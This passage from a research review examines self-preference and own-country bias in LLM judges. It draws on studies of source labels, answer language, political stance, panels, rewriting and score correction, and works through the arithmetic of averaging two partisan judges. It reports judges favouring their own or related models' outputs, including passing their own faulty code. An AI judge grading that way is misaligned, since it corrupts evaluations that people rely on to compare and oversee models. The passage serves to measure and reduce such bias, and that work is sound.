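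Likelihood has the most direct evidence as an explanation for family bias, because Awuni and colleagues measured how it differs between same-family and other-family answers. It could also explain bias between families. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that keeping one model family only for judging may not remove the bias, because developers train on overlapping collections of text. But developers everywhere use much of the same public web. For likelihood to make judges prefer models from their own country, developers there would have to share text that foreign developers lack, which is more plausible for answers in Chinese than in English. The four-family data could provide a first test, because Qwen and Yi are Chinese and Llama and Gemma are American. If likelihood produces own-country preference, the Qwen judge should find Yi's answers more likely than equally good answers from Llama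 or Gemma. However, Awuni and colleagues have published only the averages for same-family and other-family answers.

A judge can favour an answer because it makes the same mistake itself, whether or not the model that wrote the answer is related to it. In mathematics and programming, there is little reason to expect models from the same country to share more mistakes than models from different countries. They might on questions about law, history or disputed territory, if developers in one country train their models to give the same contested answer. An answer key would help with those questions only if the countries on both sides of the dispute had accepted it.

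Labelling an answer with its author can affect how a judge scores every model the label describes. The label "another language model" applies equally to a model from the judge's own family and to a foreign rival, so it creates self-preference without family or own-country preference. A label that names a developer or a country could create either. In a sealed evaluation, two states could approve code that removes such labels before the judge sees the answers, but the code would also have to catch answers in which a model names itself or its developer.

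## Whether a judge favours models from its own country

A Qwen judge comparing Chinese and American models could prefer other Qwen models (family preference), models from unrelated Chinese developers such as DeepSeek (own-country preference), or any answer labelled as coming from China, whoever wrote it. Each bias would favour the Chinese models, but a judge can have one without the others, so an evaluator has to test for them separately.

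Researchers have studied in depth only judges' preference for models from their own developer. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the judges' preference for their own answers did not divide by country. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers 0.32 and 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar, at 0.65 and 0.68, while the two OpenAI judges were far above all the others, at 2.22 and 2.94.

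The same study suggests that current judges favour their developer's other models almost as much as themselves. Judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 positions higher, on average, than judges from other developers did. If a is the advantage a judge gives its own answer and b the advantage it gives its sibling's, both compared with judges from other developers, then (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares a judge with seven others, including the sibling, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 positions for a and 1.2 for b. Differences in judging ability could account for part of both.

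Qwen was the only Chinese developer in that study, so a preference for Qwen and a preference for Chinese models would have looked the same. Testing for own-country preference requires at least two unrelated developers from the same country.

### Unrelated developers from the same country

The four-family panel of Awuni and colleagues meets that requirement, since Qwen and Yi are Chinese and Llama and Gemma are American. If judges favoured models from their own country, the Qwen judge would support Yi's answers more than the Llama and Gemma judges do, and the Yi judge would do the same for Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their data would allow it, because they measured every judge's support for every candidate.

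Their published averages show what to look for. The three judges from other families gave Qwen's answers an average support of 0.544 and Yi's 0.421. Let s be the Qwen judge's support for Yi plus the Yi judge's support for Qwen. The Llama and Gemma judges' four support figures for the two Chinese candidates must then add up to 3 × (0.544 + 0.421) − s, or 2.895 − s. On average, the Chinese judges supported each other's models more than the American judges did if

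s/2 > (2.895 − s)/4, which means s > 0.965.

The published intervals for family preference suggest that this comparison would have a typical sampling error of about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to detect a country effect half the size of the average family lift of 6.7 points. A judge that favours its own family has less support left for models from other families, but in this panel that would shift the comparison by only about half a point.

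Even a clear result from two Chinese and two American model families would be weak evidence about countries in general. Four families can form two pairs in only three ways, so if nationality made no difference, grouping them by country would show the strongest mutual support one time in three. With three families from each country, that chance falls to one in 10, and with four from each, to one in 35. An evaluator who wants a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time therefore needs at least four families from each country.

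The panel also can't show which country's judges are responsible. Each judge's support always adds up to 2, so any support Chinese judges add to Chinese candidates comes out of their support for American ones. The extra support Chinese judges give Chinese candidates therefore equals the extra support American judges give American candidates, even if only one group is biased. Adding judges from a third country would help.

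Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements offers a better starting point. Its ten judges came from three Chinese developers, five American ones and the French company Mistral. Without Mistral, there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight developers, so the actual Chinese group would come out on top by chance less than 2% of the time. But the candidates chose from a fixed list instead of writing their own text, so the data could not show whether judges prefer a shared way of writing.

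*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, although it was designed to measure whether seven models treat countries evenly when they analyse international conflicts. Each model received pairs of prompts describing the same hypothetical violation of international law, with the aggressor and the target swapped. A judge then compared the two responses and scored the unevenness between them from 0 to 15, where lower is better.

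Abboud and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge and had GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, score all the pairs again. The candidates were three American models from Google and OpenAI, one from Mistral, and three Chinese models from Alibaba and MiniMax. Neither judge scored a model from its own developer, so family preference could not affect the result.

The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. With seven models and no ties, that means the rankings differed only by two swaps between neighbours. GLM scored every model higher for unevenness than Claude did, by between 1.52 and 2.17 points. If GLM had been lenient towards Chinese models, or Claude towards American ones, this gap would have been smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. The gap varied by at most 0.65 points between models, so the two judges' own-country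 preferences can't have added up to more than that, unless another difference between the judges offset them.

That is reassuring, although 0.65 points is not trivial when Claude's scores for the candidates ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. The comparison would also miss a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for American models. Scores from two people on 50 response pairs provide a partial check. On the 25 pairs that Abboud and colleagues chose at random, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.69 and GLM's was 0.66, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

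The judges had less opportunity for favouritism than in an ordinary comparison, because they looked for differences between two responses from the same model and never chose between a Chinese and an American model. The result is evidence that a Chinese and an American judge can apply the same standard to unrelated models from both countries, but only for this kind of grading.

### Why nationality may be a poor guide

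Models from one country don't necessarily resemble one another more than they resemble foreign models. The student experiments suggest that an American judge might favour a Chinese model trained on the judge's answers over an unrelated American model. Training on a foreign model's answers could therefore weaken or even reverse own-country preference.

Chinese models also seem to have absorbed a good deal from American culture. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, including several from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in China and the United States. In one survey, respondents rate how well 36 moral statements describe them. In the other, part of the World Values Survey, they rate how justifiable 19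 actions are, such as divorce and euthanasia.

Every model answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, respondents' nationality had a coefficient of −0.30 on the similarity score, meaning the models were much closer to the Americans. This lean was weaker for Chinese models, but only by 0.03. The other survey showed no sign that a model's country made a difference. Writing the questions in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced the American lean only slightly.

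The survey of moral statements is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey because it doesn't separate the Chinese and American populations well. The average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other individual Chinese people. The World Values Survey does separate the two populations, and its results are much the same.

Models from both countries answer questions about family, work and morality in similar ways, which makes it less likely that shared values would lead a Chinese judge to favour Chinese candidates on these questions. But the surveys covered personal morality, and the models differ more on national politics.

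### Labels that name a country

A judge might also respond to a label naming an answer's source. Germani and Spitale (2025) ran the largest test of such labels in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner and a Mistral model each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100%, once without a label and once with each of nine claimed sources, such as "a person", "a person from China" or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

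All four models agreed less with a statement when the label attributed it to a person from China. The effect was largest for DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, whose average rating fell by 6.2 points compared with unlabelled statements. On politics and international relations the falls were larger:

| Model | Change with the label "a person from China", in points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
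| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

This is the reverse of own-country preference, but it doesn't mean that DeepSeek marks down everything Chinese. In one case, the author label changed the standard that DeepSeek applied to the text. The statement, written by Grok 2, called for recognition of Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the label was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". In the second case, it reasoned that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China.

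The results for individual topics fit that reading. DeepSeek's rating fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.2 points on the war in Gaza. The average fall over the three topics in the group was 24.4 points, so the rating on Taiwan must have fallen by about 50 points. The penalty seems to depend on whether the statement fits the views DeepSeek associates with a Chinese person.

Models did not favour sources from their own country when the labels named a model instead of a person, either. On politics and international relations, both Grok 2 and DeepSeek agreed less with statements labelled as DeepSeek's. However, Germani and Spitale asked the models whether they agreed with a statement, not whether it was well written or correct, and a judge may disagree with an argument but still rate it as good.

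Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, changed the stated supporter of a text rather than its stated author. Four models scored two policies from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs system and one for a shared system for reporting cyber attacks. The text of each policy stayed the same except for the country or bloc named as its supporter. In one condition the model gave only a number, and in the other it also gave a short reason. The table shows scores averaged over both policies.

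| Model | What it had to give | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | Score and reason | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score and reason | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
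| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score and reason | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Score and reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The three American models scored policies with Chinese support 12 to 35 points lower than those with American support, but they hardly marked down policies with European Union support. They were therefore reacting to China and Russia in particular rather than favouring their own country, which should have lowered the scores for European support too.

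DeepSeek did not favour China in either condition. When it gave only a score, it made little difference which country supported the policy. When it also had to give a reason, it scored policies with Chinese support 13 points lower than those with American support, and its reasons mentioned data sharing and trust. Evaluators often ask a judge to explain its verdict so that they can check its reasoning, but here the request reduced the gap between Gemini's scores for policies with American and Chinese support, and created a gap in DeepSeek's. A label test therefore has to use the same prompt as the real evaluation.

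These effects may be larger or smaller on other questions. Claude's penalty for Chinese support was 8 points on the customs system and 27 on the cyber system. Each combination of model, policy and supporter had ten runs, which shows how stable the scores are for these two policies but not how much they would vary across others. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because which government supports a shared security system can affect the risk of joining it. Nobody has run the same test on proofs, where the supporter's identity has no bearing on correctness.

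The closest available evidence is an informal experiment from 2026, in which three open-weight models reviewed Python code and chose between accepting it and testing it further. The experiment varied only the name of the model that had supposedly submitted the code. None of the reviewers consistently favoured names from its own country. Qwen3.6-27B was 2.7 percentage points more likely to accept code under an American name than under a Chinese one when the instructions were in English, but 3.9 points less likely when they were in Chinese.

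This experiment is very weak evidence. It used 63 pieces of code, all written by one model, and its author checked only ten by hand. The project took about 16 hours, the reviewers ran with reasoning turned off, and none of them was a closed model. At most, it is a reason to repeat a label test in every language an evaluation will use.

Ansari and colleagues also tested whether naming the models affects current judges, using answers to real medical questions. On 200 of the questions, they told each judge which model had written each answer. This didn't make the judges favour their own answers more. Average self-preference went from 1.24 positions to 1.15, and neither Qwen judge showed a clear change. The published figures don't show how American judges treated the Qwen answers once they knew which model had written them.

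Two states can remove labels before the judging starts, but the language of an answer is harder to hide.

### The language of the answer

Two judges can appear to favour their own countries simply because each prefers answers in a different language. Zhu, Jia and colleagues tested this in *Does language bias GenAI academic evaluation in humanities and social sciences?*, using 1,150 Chinese academic papers from 23 disciplines. Each paper's authors had supplied its title and abstract in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored each version from 1 to 10 on four criteria, including rigour and originality, with instructions in the same language as the abstract. Zhu and colleagues averaged five runs for each version.

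| Judge | Average score in English | Average score in Chinese | Papers with a higher score in English | Papers with a higher score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.16 | 6.84 | 86.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.53 | 7.14 | 16.5% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o scored the English versions 0.32 points higher, and DeepSeek scored the Chinese versions 0.61 points higher. The English abstracts may have been worse, since the authors were mostly writing in a second language and Zhu and colleagues did not correct the translations. But both judges read the same abstracts, so a difference in quality can't explain the 0.92-point gap between their preferences. It does affect how much of the gap to attribute to each judge. If the English abstracts deserved 0.3 points less, about half of DeepSeek's preference was justified and GPT-4o's bias was nearly twice as large as it seems.

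Suppose that two equally good candidates each answer in the language of their own country. GPT-4o would rank the American candidate higher, and DeepSeek would rank the Chinese one higher. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that each judge favoured its own country, although each would have favoured a foreign developer just as much for answering in the same language. Requiring both candidates to answer in one language removes this effect. A candidate that writes less well in that language could still be at a disadvantage, but that would be a real difference in performance.

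The judges' written explanations would not have revealed the bias. Zhu and colleagues classified the comments in 540 of the evaluations and found that both judges were more critical of the English versions. For GPT-4o, 41.7% of evaluative remarks were negative for the English versions and 31.0% for the Chinese. Counting negative remarks would therefore have suggested that GPT-4o preferred Chinese, but it gave the English versions higher scores. It tended to soften its criticism of the English abstracts by acknowledging other views.

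Results from the two judges aren't enough to show that models generally prefer the language of their developer's country. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 and two Qwen 3 models, on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each judge saw a correct answer in one language and a wrong one in another. The paper measured a judge's preference for English by taking its accuracy when the correct answer was in English and subtracting its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that was right 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second would have a preference of 10 percentage points.

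Most of the judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When it was in the other language, some judges still preferred English, some preferred the language of the question, and the preference of others varied by language. The language of the answers generally affected the verdicts more than the language of the question. The evidence for GPT-5.1 is less reliable because the researchers showed it the answers in only one order to save money, so position bias may have affected its result.

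A judge can be accurate within each language and still compare answers across languages unfairly. If it gives every Chinese answer an extra half point, it will still pick the better of two Chinese answers and the better of two English ones. Testing the judge on one language at a time would not reveal this bias.

### Political content with the names removed

On political questions, a judge can favour its own country's side even when the answers are unlabelled, because their content may show a national viewpoint. In the unlabelled part of their experiment, Germani and Spitale found high agreement between models on nearly every topic, usually above 90%. Taiwan's sovereignty was the clearest exception. On that topic, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 91.7% with its own statements, 86.6% with Mistral's, 82.9% with o3-mini's and 56.3% with Grok 2's.

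DeepSeek's agreement with o3-mini and Grok 2 differed by 27 points even though both models are American, so the author's nationality doesn't explain this pattern. At least some of Grok 2's statements supported Taiwan's independence, which probably explains most of the difference. Even without a label, the content of two of these statements was enough to lower DeepSeek's agreement to 50%, and its output described Taiwan as self-governing and its status as disputed. Agreement was 0% when a label falsely named DeepSeek as the author.

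A judge that rewards certain political views would favour models from its own country if those models tended to express those views. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) measured the views that models express. It asked four models to write in English and Chinese about 60 issues from American and Chinese news coverage, such as American policy on Taiwan and China's response to COVID-19. Each model received 36,000 prompts, most of them ordinary requests such as a letter or an outline for a report. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the stance of every text, and its classifications matched human ones about equally well in both languages. The table shows the share of texts that were mostly or entirely critical.

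| Writer | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

When prompted in English, the Chinese and American models differed only modestly. DeepSeek was about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini was, and only slightly more critical of the United States than Llama. In Chinese, both Chinese models became much less critical of China and much more critical of the United States. The American models also criticised China less in Chinese, but their treatment of the United States barely changed. Across all issues, the prompt's language affected the models' stance slightly more than the developer's country did.

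These models were writing rather than judging, and Lim and Röttger did not test whether a model's own stance biases its grading. Such a bias is plausible but unproven. A model that writes favourably about its own country may still grade a critical essay fairly, just as a teacher can give a good mark to an argument they reject. If stance does bias grading, a Chinese judge would favour Chinese candidates more on political questions in Chinese than on the same questions in English.

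Models from the same country don't all share the same political habits either. Abboud and colleagues found that the two Qwen models were less even-handed on scenarios involving China than on the other disputes in the main test, by 1.6 and 2.4 points on the 15-point scale. For every other model, including the Chinese MiniMax-M2.7, the difference was at most 0.55. The Qwen models also rejected a scenario as false for one of the two countries but accepted it for the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs, compared with 2.8% or less for the other models. A judge with the same habit might mark an answer as factually wrong because of the country it described, though Abboud and colleagues tested Qwen only as a candidate.

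To test whether country names influenced Claude as a judge, the researchers hid them in both the prompts and the responses. Claude's scores barely changed. Agreement between its scores with and without the names was 0.97, compared with 0.99 between two runs with the names. This is good evidence that a judge can grade political answers without reacting strongly to the countries in them, at least when it has detailed criteria and compares two versions of the same scenario.

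### Technical and political questions compared

The evidence gives little reason to expect a judge to favour models from its own country on technical questions, mainly because the known causes of such a preference are weaker there. A correct program contains no national viewpoint, and a judge has few clues to a candidate's country when the labels are removed and only one language is used. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that when both answers were in the same language, judges' accuracy varied less between languages on mathematics and engineering questions than on psychology, business and economics questions.

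Germani and Spitale measured an average fall of 6.2 points for DeepSeek with the Chinese label, but the fall was much larger on political topics. It averaged 24.4 points on the three of the 24 topics that covered politics and international relations, which implies an average of about 3.6 points on the other 21. Those 21 topics include health care and the environment, so even the smaller figure doesn't come from technical questions.

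The contrast is weaker for language bias. Zhu and colleagues grouped 23 disciplines by how closely their ideas depend on Chinese culture, from literature and history to economics and psychology. They expected a larger bias in the disciplines most tied to Chinese culture, but the average difference between the languages varied by only 0.02 points across the groups. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a non-political subject is free of language bias. None of the disciplines was a natural science, so the result doesn't show how large the bias would be for physics or programming.

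A few political questions can matter even in a mostly technical test. Suppose 5 of 100 questions concern disputed political matters, and a judge scores one candidate's answers 35 points too low on each. That is about the difference between DeepSeek's agreement with its own statements on Taiwan and its agreement with Grok 2's. The candidate's average would be 1.75 points too low, which could reverse the order of two close candidates. With only one such question, the error would be 0.35 points. Reporting the political questions separately would show whether they had decided the result.

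Two states could test for own-country preference using public questions that a program can check. They would compare how often each judge wrongly passed answers of similar difficulty from unrelated developers in its own country and in the other country. None of the studies above has done this, and most other studies of checkable tasks included only one Chinese model family among their judges. The expectation of little own-country preference on technical questions is therefore based on an argument about causes and on indirect evidence, not on direct measurement. These studies also set no upper limit on the bias of a judge deliberately trained to favour one side.

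## Reducing the bias and estimating what remains

Running every comparison in both orders and adjusting for length take little effort, but neither stops a judge from favouring a related model. The simplest remedy is to choose a judge whose developer has no model among those being compared.

### A judge unrelated to the candidates

Pombal and colleagues also calculated the false-pass ratio for other models in each judge's family. On the programming tests, the ratio was 11.9 for GPT-5 grading gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, and 9.0 for gpt-oss-120B grading GPT-5. The second figure is higher than gpt-oss-120B's ratio for its own code (6.0), probably in part because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot. The two Claude judges had family ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, and Gemma 3 12B was slightly stricter with other models in its own family than with models outside it.

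A judge from another company may still be related to a candidate, and Pombal and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to measure how closely models are related. If the judge has open weights, an evaluator can measure the probability it assigns to each candidate's answers, as Awuni and colleagues recommend. A large difference between the candidates is a good reason to try another judge, though it doesn't prove bias.

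Two rival states could take a judge from a third country, but a judge weaker than the candidates would miss more of their mistakes.

### Hidden names and rewritten style

Removing model names from the answers takes almost no effort and prevents the kind of label effect that Chae and colleagues measured, but it may not reduce self-preference overall. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the real names, while small models favoured theirs more.

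Changing the wording also removes clues to authorship inside the answer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five judges and multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. The judges then compared pairs in which only one answer was right, and Mahbub and Feng kept the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

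After an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms, the judge was less likely to choose that answer when it was wrong. Human raters who saw 500 examples found the altered answers as good as the originals. The judges also reacted more strongly to changes in their own answers than to changes in other models' answers, so a loss of quality doesn't explain most of the effect.

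Self-preference rose when Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite its opponent's answer in its own words, although they had expected a complete change of style to work even better. With both answers in the judge's style, the main difference left was the conclusion, and the judge tended to choose the one it agreed with. Even when rewriting hides who wrote an answer, the judge can still favor a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself.

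Self-preference may also be smaller than these votes suggest, which would leave less for rewriting to remove. On the same reading task, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 25% to 53% of the time, depending on the opponent, but favoured them by only 6 to 8 percentage points when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control.

An evaluator who rewrites answers should rewrite both candidates' answers with the same model, one unrelated to the judge and the candidates. Otherwise the rewriting could give one side a style that the judge likes. The rewriting could also introduce or repair mistakes. With code, an evaluator can check for changes like these by running the tests again, as Mahbub and Feng did. Their restyled programs gave the same test results as the originals, and the judges became better at rejecting their own faulty programs. Essays have no equally reliable check.

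### Smaller questions in place of one verdict

When a judge must choose the better answer overall, a familiar style can influence the whole verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to limit this by asking the judge about one quality at a time. They first measured self-preference in 20 models, using pairs of answers that two other judges had rated equally good.

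The two scoring judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − baseline.

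The baseline comes from pairs of equally good answers by other models. Yang and colleagues designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge picked it both times. They also measured each model's judging ability as the share of 100 clearly unequal pairs in which it picked the better answer. The table shows seven of the 20 models.

| Judge | Judging ability | Picks its own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference, in points |
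|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 85% | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Strong judges can still be biased. Meituan's LongCat was the best of the 20 models at spotting a clearly better answer, and it also had the strongest self-preference. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, but only three of them had a self-preference within 8 points of zero. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 had the same judging ability but differed by 20 points in self-preference, so an evaluator has to test each new version. A result on one task may also not hold on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured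 other models' answers in this study, but Pombal and colleagues found it lenient towards its own faulty code.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition includes each pair of outside answers twice, designating a different answer each time. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a stable verdict, whatever kind of answer it prefers. Subtracting it adjusts for how often the judge gives unstable verdicts, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

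The pairs may not be equal in quality either. When the two scoring judges graded the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest gap allowed for a pair to count as equal. On a set of pairs chosen to be difficult, people agreed with the classification as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won at least three of the five. Across four judges with high self-preference, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of that came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The reduction for the other three must have averaged only 10% to 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall average. Asking for an explanation before the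 verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

The change in format may also have contributed to the reduction. The paper describes the ordinary condition in one place as a single choice between two answers and in another as separate scores for each answer. Because the measure counts only choices that the judge repeats when the answers are swapped, less stable verdicts would lower it without making the judge fairer. Splitting the verdict is easy enough to try, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it removes a third of the bias.

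### Panels and the errors their members share

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed using panels of smaller models from different developers as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that these panels did better than single large judges on six datasets.

Averaging scores across a panel of judges dilutes a preference that only one judge has, but not one that all of them share. If one of five judges adds 5 points to a related model's score and the others add nothing, the average rises by 1 point. If all five add 2 points, the average rises by the full 2.

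Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different families. The table shows how leniently each judge and the panel graded that judge's own code. Both columns compare false-pass rates with those for unrelated models.

| Author of the code | Ratio with the author as judge | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
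| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it still wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. A false pass needs at least two votes besides GPT-5's, so other judges were missing the same mistakes, either because the mistakes were subtle or because those judges would have made them too. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but the change wasn't statistically significant for any panel member.

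It is less clear how to choose a panel's members. Pombal and colleagues write that the improvement comes from accurate judges and, to a smaller extent, a variety of model families. But the regression behind this claim predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the panel's ratio, so it can't show which panels reduce the bias most. In that regression, more accurate members are also associated with higher self-preference.

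Kohli measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority of 100 human answers served as the reference verdict. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

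The average correlation, r, was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

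Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous questions that people also disagreed on, but Kohli estimates that question difficulty explains at most about a third of the shortfall. Weighting the judges by accuracy or modelling their individual error rates recovered no more than 11% of the shortfall.

Errors that judges share can favour one candidate, if it makes more of the mistakes that the judges miss. They also make a result look more certain than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, treating every vote as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. An evaluator should therefore calculate uncertainty from the number of questions, not the number of votes.

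The choice of panel members can also decide individual comparisons. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced four-family panel. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, and using Qwen as the only judge changed 22.1%. Two states negotiating over a panel would therefore have good reason to argue about every seat, although not all of these changes reflect family preference, because judges also differ in accuracy and in how strongly they react to answer order.

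### Correcting the scores afterwards

An evaluator who has human scores for the same answers can estimate a judge's preference by regression, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, and subtract it. Zhang and colleagues developed a correction that needs no human scores. They had ten models each answer 500 questions and judge pairs of answers from all ten, which gave 450,000 verdicts. They used the verdicts to compute Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

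Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges. For each comparison, the network takes numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, then adjusts the verdict and how much that verdict changes the ratings. On 100 new questions with human verdicts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

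The uncorrected average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who can run all ten should therefore use their average. The correction is more useful for someone who has trained the network once and can run only one judge afterwards. All of these correlations are rough because they compare ratings of only ten candidates.

Greater agreement between judges didn't always mean better ratings. When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's own answer from the network's input, the judges agreed slightly more, but their correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

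Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would reinforce any bias that most of the judges share. This matters for an international comparison, because seven of their ten judges came from Chinese developers. Three of those seven came from Zhipu AI, where Zhang did the work as an intern. If the seven had preferred Chinese models, the correction would have pulled the three American judges towards the same preference. Rival states would want a panel in which neither side has a majority, which requires at least one judge from each side.

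### One judge from each side

Suppose side A's model deserves 60 points and side B's deserves 58. Judge A adds 4 points to its own side's model, and judge B adds 6 to its own.

| | Side A's model | Side B's model | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| Judge A | 64 | 58 | +6 |
| Judge B | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| Average of the judges | 62 | 61 | +1 |

Each judge puts its own side ahead. The average names the right winner, but it halves the lead. To see why, let d be the true gap, a the favour that judge A shows its side, and b the favour that judge B shows its own. Judge A reports d + a and judge B reports d − b, so

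average = d + (a − b)/2

disagreement = (d + a) − (d − b) = a + b.

The average is wrong by half the difference between the two favours, here (4 − 6)/2 = −1. It would be right if the favours were equal, but we can't tell from the judges' scores whether they are, because the 10-point disagreement gives only their sum. The judges would report the same two gaps if their favours were 0 and 10 and the true gap were +6, or if their favours were 10 and 0 and the true gap were −4.

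If neither judge underrates its own side, the true gap lies between the two gaps they report. If both judges also put the same model ahead, that model is ahead by at least the smaller of the two reported leads. But some judges do underrate themselves, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and then the true gap can lie outside that range.

The two judges may also share a bias. Suppose both add another 3 points to side A's model because it uses more headings and lists. Their scores are now +9 and −1, and the average is +4. The disagreement is still 10, so comparing the scores does not reveal the extra error.

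Averaging also gives each state a reason to supply a more biased judge, because every point a judge adds to its own side moves the average by half a point. If one state supplies a fair judge and the other supplies one that favours its own side by 10 points, the average is wrong by 5 points, and using the fair judge alone would have been more accurate.

### Separating the two favours with reference verdicts

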